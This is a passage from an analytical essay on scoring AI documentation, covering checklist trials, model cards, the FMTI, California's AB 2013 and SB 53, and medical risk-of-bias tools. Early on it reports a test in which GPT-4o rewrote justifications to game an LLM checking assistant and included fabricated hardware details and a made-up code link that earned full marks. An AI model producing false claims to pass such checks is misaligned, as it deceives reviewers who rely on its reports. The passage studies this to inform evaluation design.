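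Of the 63 authors who completed a survey, 70% said the assistant was useful. However, it did not distinguish much between papers, telling every author that 8 to 13 of their 15 answers needed improvement. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy, often because the assistant had overlooked something in the paper, and 14 were about it being too strict.

Authors seem to have revised their checklist responses more than their papers. When asked what they would change, 14 said they would expand their justifications, and six said they would add details about their experiments, data or computing. Of the 40 authors who submitted the same paper twice, 39 rewrote at least one justification, and more than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. After a rewrite, the assistant's mark improved 13% of the time and fell 5% of the time. The mark also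 changed 19% of the time when authors changed neither the answer nor the justification, so some of the improvement may be noise.

Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could game the assistant. They had another language model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications without changing the papers. It made three attempts, received the assistant's feedback after each, and kept the best-scoring version of every answer. They ran the final versions through the assistant three times to allow for random variation. Average marks rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were false. The assistant gave full marks to one that described hardware the paper never mentioned and to another that gave a made-up web address for the code. It could not open links, but it had the paper's text and could have checked the hardware claim against it.

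This early result comes from models that are now well out of date. Current models may catch more fabrications, but they can also write more convincing ones, so anyone who uses a language model to check forms today would need to repeat the test.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, recommends a standard set of sections for model cards but does not check whether developers fill them in. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the site in October 2022. Of its 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Software searched the cards for keywords from each section, so the figures below show whether a card covers a subject but not how well.

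| Section | Share of all cards | Share of the 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Software can also fill gaps in model cards. Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 had text that exactly matched a template from tools that build a model and write part of its card. These tools record carbon emissions automatically, which gives readers useful information if the figure is right. But this works only for facts that software can measure, which leaves out most of what a reader wants to know about a model's risks.

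Coverage of technical subjects looks better in a more recent sample. In late 2025, *AI Transparency Atlas* reported that over 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards covered evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but more than 80% did not address interpretability, or how people can understand the model's workings. The difference from 2022 does not measure progress, because *AI Transparency Atlas* used a far smaller sample and read the cards differently.

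Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was about 600 words long. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with downloads of 92 similar models. For the first 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group. For the other 16, which got their cards a week later, downloads rose by 29%, while the comparison group showed no significant change.

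Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't explain why the batches differ, although the researchers suggest it may have hidden an effect in the first batch. With so few models, chance is at least as likely an explanation as the holiday. Downloads are also a poor measure of a card's quality, since a clear account of a model's limitations should discourage some people from using it.

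### From hundreds of manuscripts to a dozen developers

None of these studies tested large companies that know the public will see their scores. An author who ignores a checklist can still publish, probably without readers ever knowing, but a developer that leaves out an item may drop in a ranking, get press coverage for the omission or face a regulator. Public scoring could therefore have a much larger effect than a journal's email.

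Requiring a checklist could also have a smaller effect on AI documentation than on medical reports for the items that matter most. A medical author who forgot to say how patients were assigned to groups can add a sentence when asked. A developer that says nothing about its training data has usually chosen not to, and a specific request won't change a decision made for commercial or legal reasons. Because the trials show the effect on authors who overlook items, they offer little guidance on developers who refuse to report them.

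Companies also watch one another, so if one developer starts publishing its risk thresholds, others may follow or may decide that they no longer need to compete on openness. Randomised trials generally assume that treating one participant doesn't affect the others. That assumption is reasonable when the participants are strangers submitting to a journal, but not when they are a dozen rival companies.

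Staff time is less of an obstacle. At the doctoral student's pace of about 11 minutes an item, one person could check 100 items for each of 13 developers in six working weeks, though long system cards would take more time. The FMTI team already does something similar when it sends companies their draft scores and discusses the gaps with them.

The team could turn that step into a trial by randomising items instead of companies. The average draft score in 2025 was 31, so the 13 companies were missing about 900 points between them. The team could pick half of each company's missing items at random, send specific requests about those first, and wait a few weeks before raising the rest. If companies disclosed more on the first half during that time, the requests would be the likely reason. Some companies might work through the whole list as soon as they received the first letter, which would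 make the effect look smaller than it was. Every company would have had the same requests by the end, so the final ranking would still be fair.

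## Observation of scored developers: box-ticking and new information

Nobody has run such a trial on AI developers. The evidence on how scoring affects them comes from observing what they publish when they know somebody will score it, or when a law requires them to publish. They have added a good deal of real information, along with sentences that satisfy a checklist item but tell the reader almost nothing.

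### How a point can reward an empty sentence

A company can tick boxes without being dishonest. The FMTI team publishes its items, so a company can read them before writing its documentation. On a yes-or-no item, the company gets the full point once it meets the standard, and adding detail doesn't raise its score. But the added detail may help a competitor, give a plaintiff evidence, or commit the company to a figure that turns out to be wrong.

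A simple equation gives the value of an answer to the company:

U(d) = b·1[d ≥ t] + v(d) − c(d)

Here d is the amount of detail and t is the amount needed for the point. The company gets b, the value of the point, only if d is at least t. It gains v(d) when readers use the detail and loses c(d) by providing it.

Suppose a checklist point is worth 5 to a company, a vague sentence that earns the point costs 1, and a full account costs 20. If the company gains nothing from readers using the detail, it nets 4 from the vague sentence and loses 15 on the full account, so it writes the vague sentence. If the index stops accepting vague sentences, the company does best to write nothing. A second company that expects a full account to bring in another 30 from customers will write one under either rule, or with no index.

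How much a reader learns from a sentence depends on whether the company would have written it anyway:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(sentence | fact is true) / P(sentence | fact is false)

The FMTI, for example, used to give credit for "text generation." Every language model generates text, so a company could write this whatever its model was good at. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the reader's odds do not change.

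In 1975, when central banks were trying to control the money supply, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. "Goodhart's law" now means that a measure works less well once it becomes a target. Before the FMTI existed, a company that described its training data was probably open about other things too. Now that the list is public, a company can improve its disclosure on the listed subjects and neglect the rest.

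Goodhart's law is less of a threat to the narrow reading of a score. A company that publishes a real fact to earn a point has disclosed more, whatever its motive. But readers have less reason to infer that the company is open about matters not on the list.

### Boilerplate in annual reports

Since 2005, US regulators have required listed companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports. Critics complain of boilerplate, standard wording that would fit almost any company. In 2017 the accounting researchers Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence reported that the median annual report had grown from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, while the text had become more repetitive and less specific. Risk factors were one of three subjects that accounted for nearly all of the growth.

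Other studies found useful information in the same sections. Campbell and colleagues reported in 2014 that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that investors took this information into account. In 2016, Hope, Hu and Lu measured how specific the risk sections were by dividing the number of names, places, dates and amounts by the number of words. Investors reacted more strongly to the more specific filings. The requirement evidently produced both padding and information, and even a crude count helped to distinguish them.

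### Cheap and costly items on the FMTI

If the equation is roughly right, we would expect companies to answer the least burdensome items and skip the most burdensome ones, unless an answer helps them sell something. The 2025 results fit this fairly well. Wan and colleagues used similar sets of items for a model's capabilities, its risks and its mitigations (measures to reduce those risks). The table shows how many of the 13 companies earned each point.

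| Subject | Lists what it trained for, considered or used | Publishes test results | Publishes the code and prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Capability results, which 12 companies published, are the exception. Good results attract customers and investors, whereas published risk results could help someone suing the company, as Wan and colleagues point out. The first column also reflects the stricter 2025 rules, since companies that missed the capabilities point tended to list what their models could do but not what they had trained them to do.

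On the items about usage data, Writer earned all five points and IBM four, although no company gave detailed figures on how much people use its model. Both told the team that they lack information from the businesses that deploy their models, and presumably earned some of their points that way. Anthropic, which had published findings from a million conversations, earned three. It is useful to know that Writer does not have the figures, but it is hard to see why that should count for more than Anthropic's data.

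### New information or better form-filling?

Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points between the 2025 drafts and the final versions, mostly because companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers. Each company did this for an average of 18.9 items, so scores rose about one point for every two items changed. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. A company could gain a point by publishing a new fact, linking to a page that the searchers had missed, or explaining an existing disclosure more clearly. The average rise includes all three kinds of gain, so it overstates how much new information the public got.

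The 2024 edition allows a closer look because the team scored three companies, each for the same model and on the same list as the year before.

| Company | Model | 2023 score | 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | 54 | 60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 48 | 49 |

AI21 Labs gained 50 points without changing its model. New information accounted for roughly half of its 2024 points, or about 37, which would explain up to three quarters of the gain. The rest must have come from better evidence about things already public. OpenAI also filled in the form and gained one point, so filling in the form does not by itself raise a score much.

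Developers published new information that year on an average of 16.6 items each. Several disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10^23 operations for Jurassic-2, so readers can work out that the model took less than a hundredth of the computing power that brings a model under SB 53.

The company's figure for carbon emissions was much less helpful. The company reported emissions of 2 to 300 tons and energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. Dividing emissions by energy use gives a carbon intensity anywhere from that of almost carbon-free electricity to roughly the US grid average. A reader who had only the energy figure could have guessed nearly the same range of emissions. A yes-or-no mark cannot show this difference between the two disclosures.

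Disclosures about how companies protect their model weights from theft also appear to have improved. Earlier research found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would secure their weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 FMTI, eight of 13 companies earned the point for describing their measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of the disclosures. The companies and standards differ between the two assessments, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

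IBM's score of 95 probably reflects real openness too. IBM earned six points that no other company did, and it was the only one to name its licensed data sources. It also advertises its models to businesses as trustworthy, so it has a commercial reason to publish more than the index requires. However, the risk results that Wan and colleagues quote from IBM's report are for Granite 3.0, while the index assessed Granite 3.3.

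Splitting up each group suggests that the 2025 gap between companies that wrote their own reports (54) and the others (25) also overstates the importance of form-filling.

| Who wrote the report | Companies | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| The company | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| The company | Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI | 36.5 |
| The FMTI team, with the company's feedback | Anthropic, DeepSeek | 39 |
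| The FMTI team | Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 18 |

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs account for most of the gap. The four large companies that wrote their own reports scored no higher than the two that only commented on the team's version.

### What the companies might have published anyway

Bommasani and colleagues warn that it is hard to know why companies change what they disclose, because companies rarely give their reasons and several pressures usually act at once. They cite Kogen's 2022 study of an index that ranks technology companies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read internal documents, interviewed people at companies and campaign groups, and concluded that the index had influenced companies. Interviews can reveal how employees used a ranking in internal arguments, although people who work with an index may overrate its effect.

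Comparing previously scored companies with unscored ones gives better evidence. Raji and Buolamwini made this comparison for face recognition in 2019. An earlier audit had found that systems from three companies performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. By the second audit, those three had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two newly audited companies had large ones.

In the 2024 FMTI, by contrast, the eight developers that had also been scored in 2023 and the six new ones both averaged about 58. If being ranked in public had made the first eight more open, they should have scored higher than the new ones. The request for a report, which went to every developer, explains the rise in scores better. This evidence is weak, since the new developers could read the 2023 list and every developer in the comparison had agreed to take part.

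Without unscored companies for comparison, the FMTI's history cannot show what developers would have published anyway. New laws, customers' questions and rivals' documents could all have changed their behaviour over the same years. The scores also cannot show whether companies became more open in general or moved their effort to the listed subjects. The FMTI team could test this by writing 20 extra items, keeping them secret and scoring them alongside the public ones in two successive editions. Improvement on only the public items would suggest that companies were writing for the index.

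### California's training-data statements

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data that covers twelve subjects, including data sources, copyright and personal information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the legislature weakened the bill before passing it. After objections from industry, lawmakers replaced "a description" with "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points as a range. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that the statute does not define how much detail a high-level summary needs.

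In a short document posted online, OpenAI lists publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The 44-word passage includes no name, date or amount, so it would score zero on Hope, Hu and Lu's measure. By contrast, IBM's FMTI answer about the cost of its model has five dollar amounts in 39 words. IBM put the total at $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. The two companies were answering different questions, and the FMTI team does not audit such figures, but an outsider could at least try to disprove IBM's.

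Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube. It said its datasets "may include" copyrighted material, which would be true even if they contained none. Anthropic gave the most detail of the three and tried to cover everything the law lists, so a twelve-item checklist could well give it full marks. Shen and colleagues still found none of the statements specific enough to guarantee protection of personal data or copyright. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) likewise described the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as general and close to the law's wording.

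The law gives developers little reason to go further. It doesn't assign enforcement to a particular agency, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A copyright case can cost far more. Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. If naming its datasets raised a company's risk of a settlement that large by one in 10,000, the expected cost would be $150,000, equal to 60 maximum fines. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally choose to break the disclosure law rather than expose itself to copyright or privacy claims.

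xAI went to court to block AB 2013, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets. A federal court ruled against the company in March, and xAI is appealing, according to Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. Its argument is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement. If a few general sentences satisfy the law, xAI could comply without revealing any secrets.

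Orr compares the existing statements to "transparency theater". He doubts that longer lists of data would help much, because they would still leave out why a developer chose the data and how its software selected web pages. But companies could answer an item about their reasons with boilerplate too, such as "we select data for quality".

The European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content and provides a template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) applies quality criteria to developers' published summaries. Researchers could also compare a company's European summary with its Californian statement for the same model. The company and the data would be the same, so most of any difference in detail would come from the law. However, researchers could not easily separate the effect of the template from that of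 Europe's much larger fines.

### Promises under SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to write a safety framework and follow it. In May 2026, OpenAI published one in which it promised to assign each new model a tier from one to three on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. According to Forlini, OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

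OpenAI did publish risk evaluations for GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older internal Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. The Midas Project complains that the older framework does not cover loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with SB 53, and describes the newer framework as an explanation of how its existing practices fit the regulations.

A rater checking whether OpenAI publishes risk evaluations would probably give Astra's system card the point, even though the company's own promises call for 12 tiers across the three releases and none appear. A general checklist is poorly suited to catching such omissions because each company makes different promises.

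This arrangement could also encourage vaguer promises. Watchdogs have something definite to check when a developer commits to four tiers per model, but not when it commits to "appropriate assessments". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California makes in implementing the law. If the state requires very little detail, companies that wrote specific frameworks will have taken on a legal risk that their rivals avoided.

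ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, says that SB 53 also has no systematic way to verify compliance and predicts that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The complaint about OpenAI did come from a watchdog and reach the public through the press. The law does preserve some evidence for later checks, because developers that redact a document must keep the unredacted information for five years (JD Supra, *California SB 53*).

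Somebody has to check even precise disclosures, as food labels show. According to Shen and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of products in 1994 and found that 48% misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. A label with a wrong number would pass any checklist that only requires a number to be present.

### When a complete document is hard to use

Long documents create a different problem because they take hours to read. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, collected 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words. At 240 words a minute, a system card of average length would take more than two hours to read, and the whole collection would take 33 hours. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models in the week before the count came out.

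Suppose a hospital manager has 20 minutes to find one passage about drug dosing errors, and can read 4,800 words. If the passage could be anywhere, she has about a 16% chance of reaching it in an average system card and a 48% chance in a card of 10,000 words. Headings and search tools improve her odds, and a language model can read the whole card for her. All of these help less if she doesn't know to look for a particular limitation.

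A company can gain checklist points by adding passages to a document but not by shortening it, and a passage earns the same point whether it is in the summary or on page 140. Length does not guarantee completeness, as the system cards in Angulo and colleagues' audit showed.

Long cards still help researchers who want to repeat a test and need details that would distract the hospital manager. But Campsie and colleagues found that even specialists may struggle to compare two long cards, because developers often run different tests or run the same test under different conditions.

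### Writing for a particular reader

One response is to choose a document's audience before its contents. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that investors, governments, campaign groups and researchers make different decisions and cannot all get what they need from one report. Benchmark scores may help a researcher but mean little to an investor, who needs to know where the main risks are and who in the company is responsible for them. Partnership on AI, which has published its own disclosure recommendations, employs Wallace and is a client of Allison-Hope.

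The idea of material information comes from financial reporting, where information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decisions. Applied to model documentation, this standard makes it a fault to bury a serious limitation in a long document, whereas most checklists would still award the point for disclosing it.

Shen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by matching readers' questions about training data with the least information that would answer them.

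| Reader's question | What the reader needs | Does AB 2013 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train on personal information? | A statement about the datasets | Yes |
| Did it train on my book? | A way to search the training data | No |
| Does the data represent my patients? | A large random sample, or all the data | No |

A perfect summary under AB 2013 could answer only the first of these. The paper also criticises the FMTI for not making clear what each of its data items is meant to achieve, such as protecting privacy or copyright. Two of the paper's authors, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, have helped lead the index since its early editions.

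When a company designs documents around an audience, it usually decides what is material, and it may conclude that an embarrassing result is not. Separate reports for investors, regulators and the public also make it easier for the company to emphasise different things to each. Allison-Hope and Wallace want standard topics and formats so that readers can compare companies. This brings back something like a checklist, though with items chosen to inform a particular reader's decision.

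## Alternatives to a single total

Medical researchers responded to the failures of summed quality scales by judging each possible flaw separately. *Recommendations by Cochrane Review Groups for assessment of the risk of bias* calls this the component approach, as opposed to the scale approach, which combines everything into one score. AI researchers have begun to build similar alternatives for reports on safety tests.

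### How medicine replaced its quality scales

Cochrane introduced its first risk-of-bias tool in 2008 (Savović, Weeks and colleagues, 2014, *Evaluation of the Cochrane Collaboration’s tool for assessing the risk of bias*). Reviewers describe how a trial handled features known to affect bias, such as randomisation and blinding, then judge the risk from each as low, high or unclear. Cochrane's first principle for assessing risk of bias is "Do not use quality scales" (quoted in *A critique of narrative reviews of the evidence-base for ECT in depression*).

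The second version, RoB 2, became available in 2019. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* describes its five domains: randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. Reviewers answer short questions in each domain, and an algorithm suggests a judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk. Reviewers judge one outcome at a time, because a trial may measure deaths well and pain badly. High risk in any one domain makes the whole result high risk, so the overall judgement is not an average.

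AMSTAR 2 is a 16-item tool for judging systematic reviews. In *AMSTAR 2*, Shea, Reeves and colleagues (2017) say they do not intend it to produce an overall score. Users instead rate their confidence in a review based on its weaknesses, and seven of the items count as critical. Under the usual rule, set out in *The Effectiveness of Preventative Interventions to Reduce Mental Health Problems*, one critical weakness lowers confidence to "low" and more than one lowers it to "critically low", however good the rest of the review is. A review that fails only one item would score 94% on a plain count, but if that item is critical, its rating is "low".

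### Raters still disagree

Dropping the total did not make raters agree. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, two outside reviewers who had not seen the original ratings re-rated 109 trials that Cochrane authors had rated with the first tool. The outside reviewers resolved their differences before the comparison, so the study measures agreement between the two groups' final ratings. Kappa for the overall judgement was 0.02, which is about chance level. For the separate domains, the median kappa was 0.19 and the highest was 0.62, for random sequence generation.

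*RoB 2* lists only moderate reliability, confusing domains and frequent "unclear" judgements among the reasons for revising the original Cochrane tool. But when Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues tested the new version in *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*, kappa for the overall judgement was just 0.16. The way RoB 2 combines domains may be partly responsible. If two raters agree on 90% of judgements in each of five domains, and agreement in one domain is independent of agreement in the others, they agree on all five in only 59% of trials (0.9^5), and a single disagreement can change the overall result.

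Detailed instructions seem to help. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, spent about 40 hours on practice ratings and writing instructions for one review. Agreement was then 0.11 on the first five studies and 0.42 on the other 11, while the time per study fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. Some teams report much higher agreement. The two raters in *Effectiveness of Adult Health Promotion Interventions Delivered Through Professional Sport* had a kappa of 0.91 with RoB 2, but they were colleagues working on the same review, and outsiders might not have reproduced their ratings.

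AMSTAR 2 does better, though agreement varies widely between its items. In *A comparison of two assessment tools used in overviews of systematic reviews*, three raters applied it to 31 reviews, and their median agreement was 0.61 on Gwet's coefficients. Agreement was 0.97 on whether a review listed the studies it had excluded, but 0.19 on whether it satisfactorily explained differences between results. The second item takes more judgment because raters have to decide what counts as a satisfactory explanation.

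A total can be more reliable than the judgements that replace it. In *External Validation of a Measurement Tool to Assess Systematic Reviews (AMSTAR)*, two raters applied the original 11-item AMSTAR to 42 reviews. Their totals had a kappa of 0.84, compared with 0.63 for a single global judgement of each review. Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in a sum. Other raters may agree less, since *Inter-rater reliability of AMSTAR is dependent on the pair of reviewers* found kappas from 0.41 to 0.69 depending on who was rating. Still, the case against totals rests more on validity than on reliability.

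Users also add totals to tools that don't have them. *Text Messaging in Cancer-Supportive Care* gave each of the first Cochrane tool's seven items 2 points for low risk, 1 for unclear and 0 for high, and called any trial with 8 points or more low-risk. Under that rule, a trial counts as low-risk with six unclear items and one low-risk item, or with three high-risk items and four low-risk ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of nature-based interventions (NBIs)*, a protocol, plans to rate reviews by "the total score of the AMSTAR2", although the tool's developers never intended it to have one.

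### STREAM: grading the report of a single test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Its 28 criteria concern the threat the test addresses, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's best performance, the results, the comparison with human experts or another baseline, and how the company interpreted the findings.

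Each criterion has a minimum and a further requirement for full credit. For statistical uncertainty, the minimum is a labelled confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit generally also requires the number of test runs. A report that meets both requirements gets 1 point, and one that meets only the minimum gets 0.5. A report that gives only the number of runs gets 0, because the extra information cannot replace the minimum.

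The information has to be in the report itself, so a link to the benchmark's original paper earns no credit. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement about it. That way, a company doesn't lose credit for withholding instructions that could help an attacker.

Although the grades are numbers, McCaslin and colleagues display them as a grid with a row for each criterion and a column for each test. They consider a report sufficient for outside scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, so a report that scores 90% on a list of minimum requirements is still insufficient. If every report fails, the pass-or-fail result alone doesn't distinguish a nearly complete report from a nearly empty one, but the partial grades in the grid do.

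*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025. For its best-documented test, the report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the one on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. All three reports missed the same seven criteria, which include giving an example question and stating what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

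The grid also shows differences between omissions that would count equally in a total. All three companies used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work. Google gave confidence intervals but left out human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no confidence intervals. Someone deciding whether a model is dangerous probably needs the expert scores more. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

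Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, but only one made the first assessment of Google's report. All three authors, who had also helped write STREAM, then settled the grades in meetings and invited comments from the companies. They published a reason for each grade, which makes the grid easy to challenge item by item. They didn't publish how often the analysts had agreed, so outsiders don't know how repeatable the grades are.

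### Who did the testing, and who else reported it

STREAM concentrates on the test, while *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) also covers the circumstances around it. Its template includes who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors using the template should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout.

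Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on these nine components, from 0 (no information) to 2 (a comprehensive account). The average was 1.25 for what the auditors tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes conflicts of interest. Only three reports gave any information on integrity, mostly about people recruited for human comparisons rather than the auditors.

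They also print an average for each report, which again obscures differences between reports. A January 2024 report from Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and a report by the British and American AI safety institutes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet both earned 11 of the 18 possible points. Apollo got full marks for its methods and review but none for describing its auditors or their access. The institutes got one point on each of those four components. This difference would matter to a reader worried about the auditors' independence, although neither report earned any points for integrity.

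Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, go further in avoiding grades. Since June 2026 they have described a public website that combines benchmark descriptions, test results and facts about models, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It attaches four signals to the results:

| Signal | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Which basic settings for rerunning the test are missing |
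| Completeness | A number from 0 to 1 for how much of a 28-field form is filled in for the benchmark |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or somebody else reported the result, and known risks of the benchmark |
| Comparability | A warning when scores differ by more than 5% between setups or organisations |

Readers get a plain-language summary by default, and researchers can switch to the technical details. Reuel and colleagues assign no letter grades, pass marks or completeness rankings, but completeness is still a total, so anyone could sort the benchmarks by it.

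The median completeness was 10.7%, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the database that supplies much of the descriptive information. The low median may therefore reflect gaps in that database as well as in what people published. The comparability result depends less on the form. Where more than one organisation reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases, so readers often have good reason to ask how each organisation ran the test.

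### Allowing "unknown" as an answer

Suppose three evaluators test a model whose training data they cannot inspect, and one checklist item is whether that data included the test questions. The first writes that it did not, the second writes that nobody outside the company can know, and the third leaves the item blank. If the rater gives a point only for a definite answer, the first evaluator gets the point and the other two get nothing, so the second would have scored higher by pretending to know.

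Angulo and colleagues try to remove this incentive in their disclosure form. For each kind of contamination, an evaluator can enter "controlled", "not controlled", "not applicable" or "unknown". An evaluator who enters "unknown" should give one of three reasons: nobody reporting the score could verify the answer, nobody checked although somebody still could, or the answer is being withheld as confidential.

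Readers can also use the reasons to decide whom to ask next. An evaluator often needs the developer's help to find out what was in the training data, so "Nobody could verify this" is a reasonable entry for that question. The same entry is suspicious when the question is whether the model looked up the answers, because the evaluator can usually check that in the test's own records.

In a sample record from a medical genetics test, the evaluators claim to have prevented the model from finding answers during the test. They turned off network access and read the transcripts, but nobody monitored whether the model broke out of its test environment. The software that checks the form flags this claim, and under the form's current rules the entry becomes "unknown".

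Staufer and colleagues reward candour more directly. A report gets full marks for that part if it states that there was no outside review and justifies this. In medicine, Shea and colleagues took a stricter approach, removing the "cannot answer" option from AMSTAR and telling raters to mark missing information as "No". A reader deciding how far to trust a review can reasonably count an unexplained omission against it, but a disclosure score that treats "we don't know" the same as saying nothing gives developers no reason to admit it.

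If every "unknown" earned a full point, evaluators could raise the score just by writing it. It is safer to count these answers separately and publish the reasons for them. The form would still rely on evaluators' self-reports, and Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that it can reveal missing claims but cannot prevent false ones. They have not yet tested how well evaluators can fill it in or how well readers understand it.

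### What a total is still good for

The best argument for a total is that people will read it. All the policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time for technical detail. Staufer and colleagues' interviewees said much the same. A complete FMTI profile has 1,300 marks for 13 companies, and few legislators or journalists will go through them. A fall in the average from 58 to 41 fits in a headline, though explaining what changed may take a page.

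A total may also motivate companies. If a manager asks why a rival scored 20 points more, staff may get time to publish the missing information. This is plausible, though the FMTI's history cannot confirm it. A list of missing items is a more useful target because it shows a company what to publish. The total mainly adds competition, and it also encourages companies to collect the easiest points.

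Profiles have drawbacks too. A company can advertise only its five best items, and a critic can cite only the five worst. Each mark is also less certain than the total, because disagreements between raters can cancel out in a total but not in a single mark, so a profile should show which marks the raters disputed.

Experience in medicine suggests that leaving out the total will not stop people from calculating one. A project would probably do better to publish a total with a range and its alternatives than to leave others to calculate it. But the profile should come first, and the project shouldn't rank companies whose totals are too close to separate.

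### One system card shown three ways

An invented system card shows the difference. Two raters check it against 40 items, ten on each of four subjects, and give half a point for partial reporting. They initially disagree by half a point on each of eight items and settle these by discussion. Two items do not apply, leaving 38.

As a total, the card gets 59%:

(19 + 0.5 × 7) / 38 = 22.5 / 38 ≈ 59%

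As a profile, it looks like this:

| Subject | Reported | Partly reported | "Unknown", with a reason | Absent | Not applicable | Raters first disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and computing power | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Capability tests | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety tests | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Monitoring after release | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A hospital interested in safety tests can see that the card fully reports only three of the ten items, and that the raters had the most trouble with this subject. A researcher can see that the developer admitted not knowing two facts about its data. Each row is still a subtotal, so both readers would need the list of items to find out what is missing.

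The third version is the total with a range. The raters settled five of the eight disagreements at the higher mark and three at the lower one. Always choosing the lower mark would have reduced the card's total by 2.5 points, and always choosing the higher one would have raised it by 1.5. The project could therefore publish "59%, or 53% to 63% depending on how the disputes are settled". Given that range, another card with 62% would not clearly be more complete than this one.

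That range covers only the disagreements between these two raters. The card would score 50% if only full reports counted and 68% if any mention did. Giving safety tests half the total weight would change the score much less, to 57%. None of these figures accounts for a passage that both raters missed or a false statement in the card.

### What a defensible score would publish

Anyone who publishes a total should publish enough for others to recalculate and challenge it. At a minimum, that means:

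- The final mark for every item, with the document version, the page that supports the mark, and the reason for any "not applicable" or "unknown".
- Both raters' marks from before their discussion, with agreement for each item as well as for the whole list.
- The totals and ranks under other reasonable weights and credit rules, including full reports only, half credit and any mention.
- The results of spot checks that compare a random sample of disclosures with the developer's internal records.

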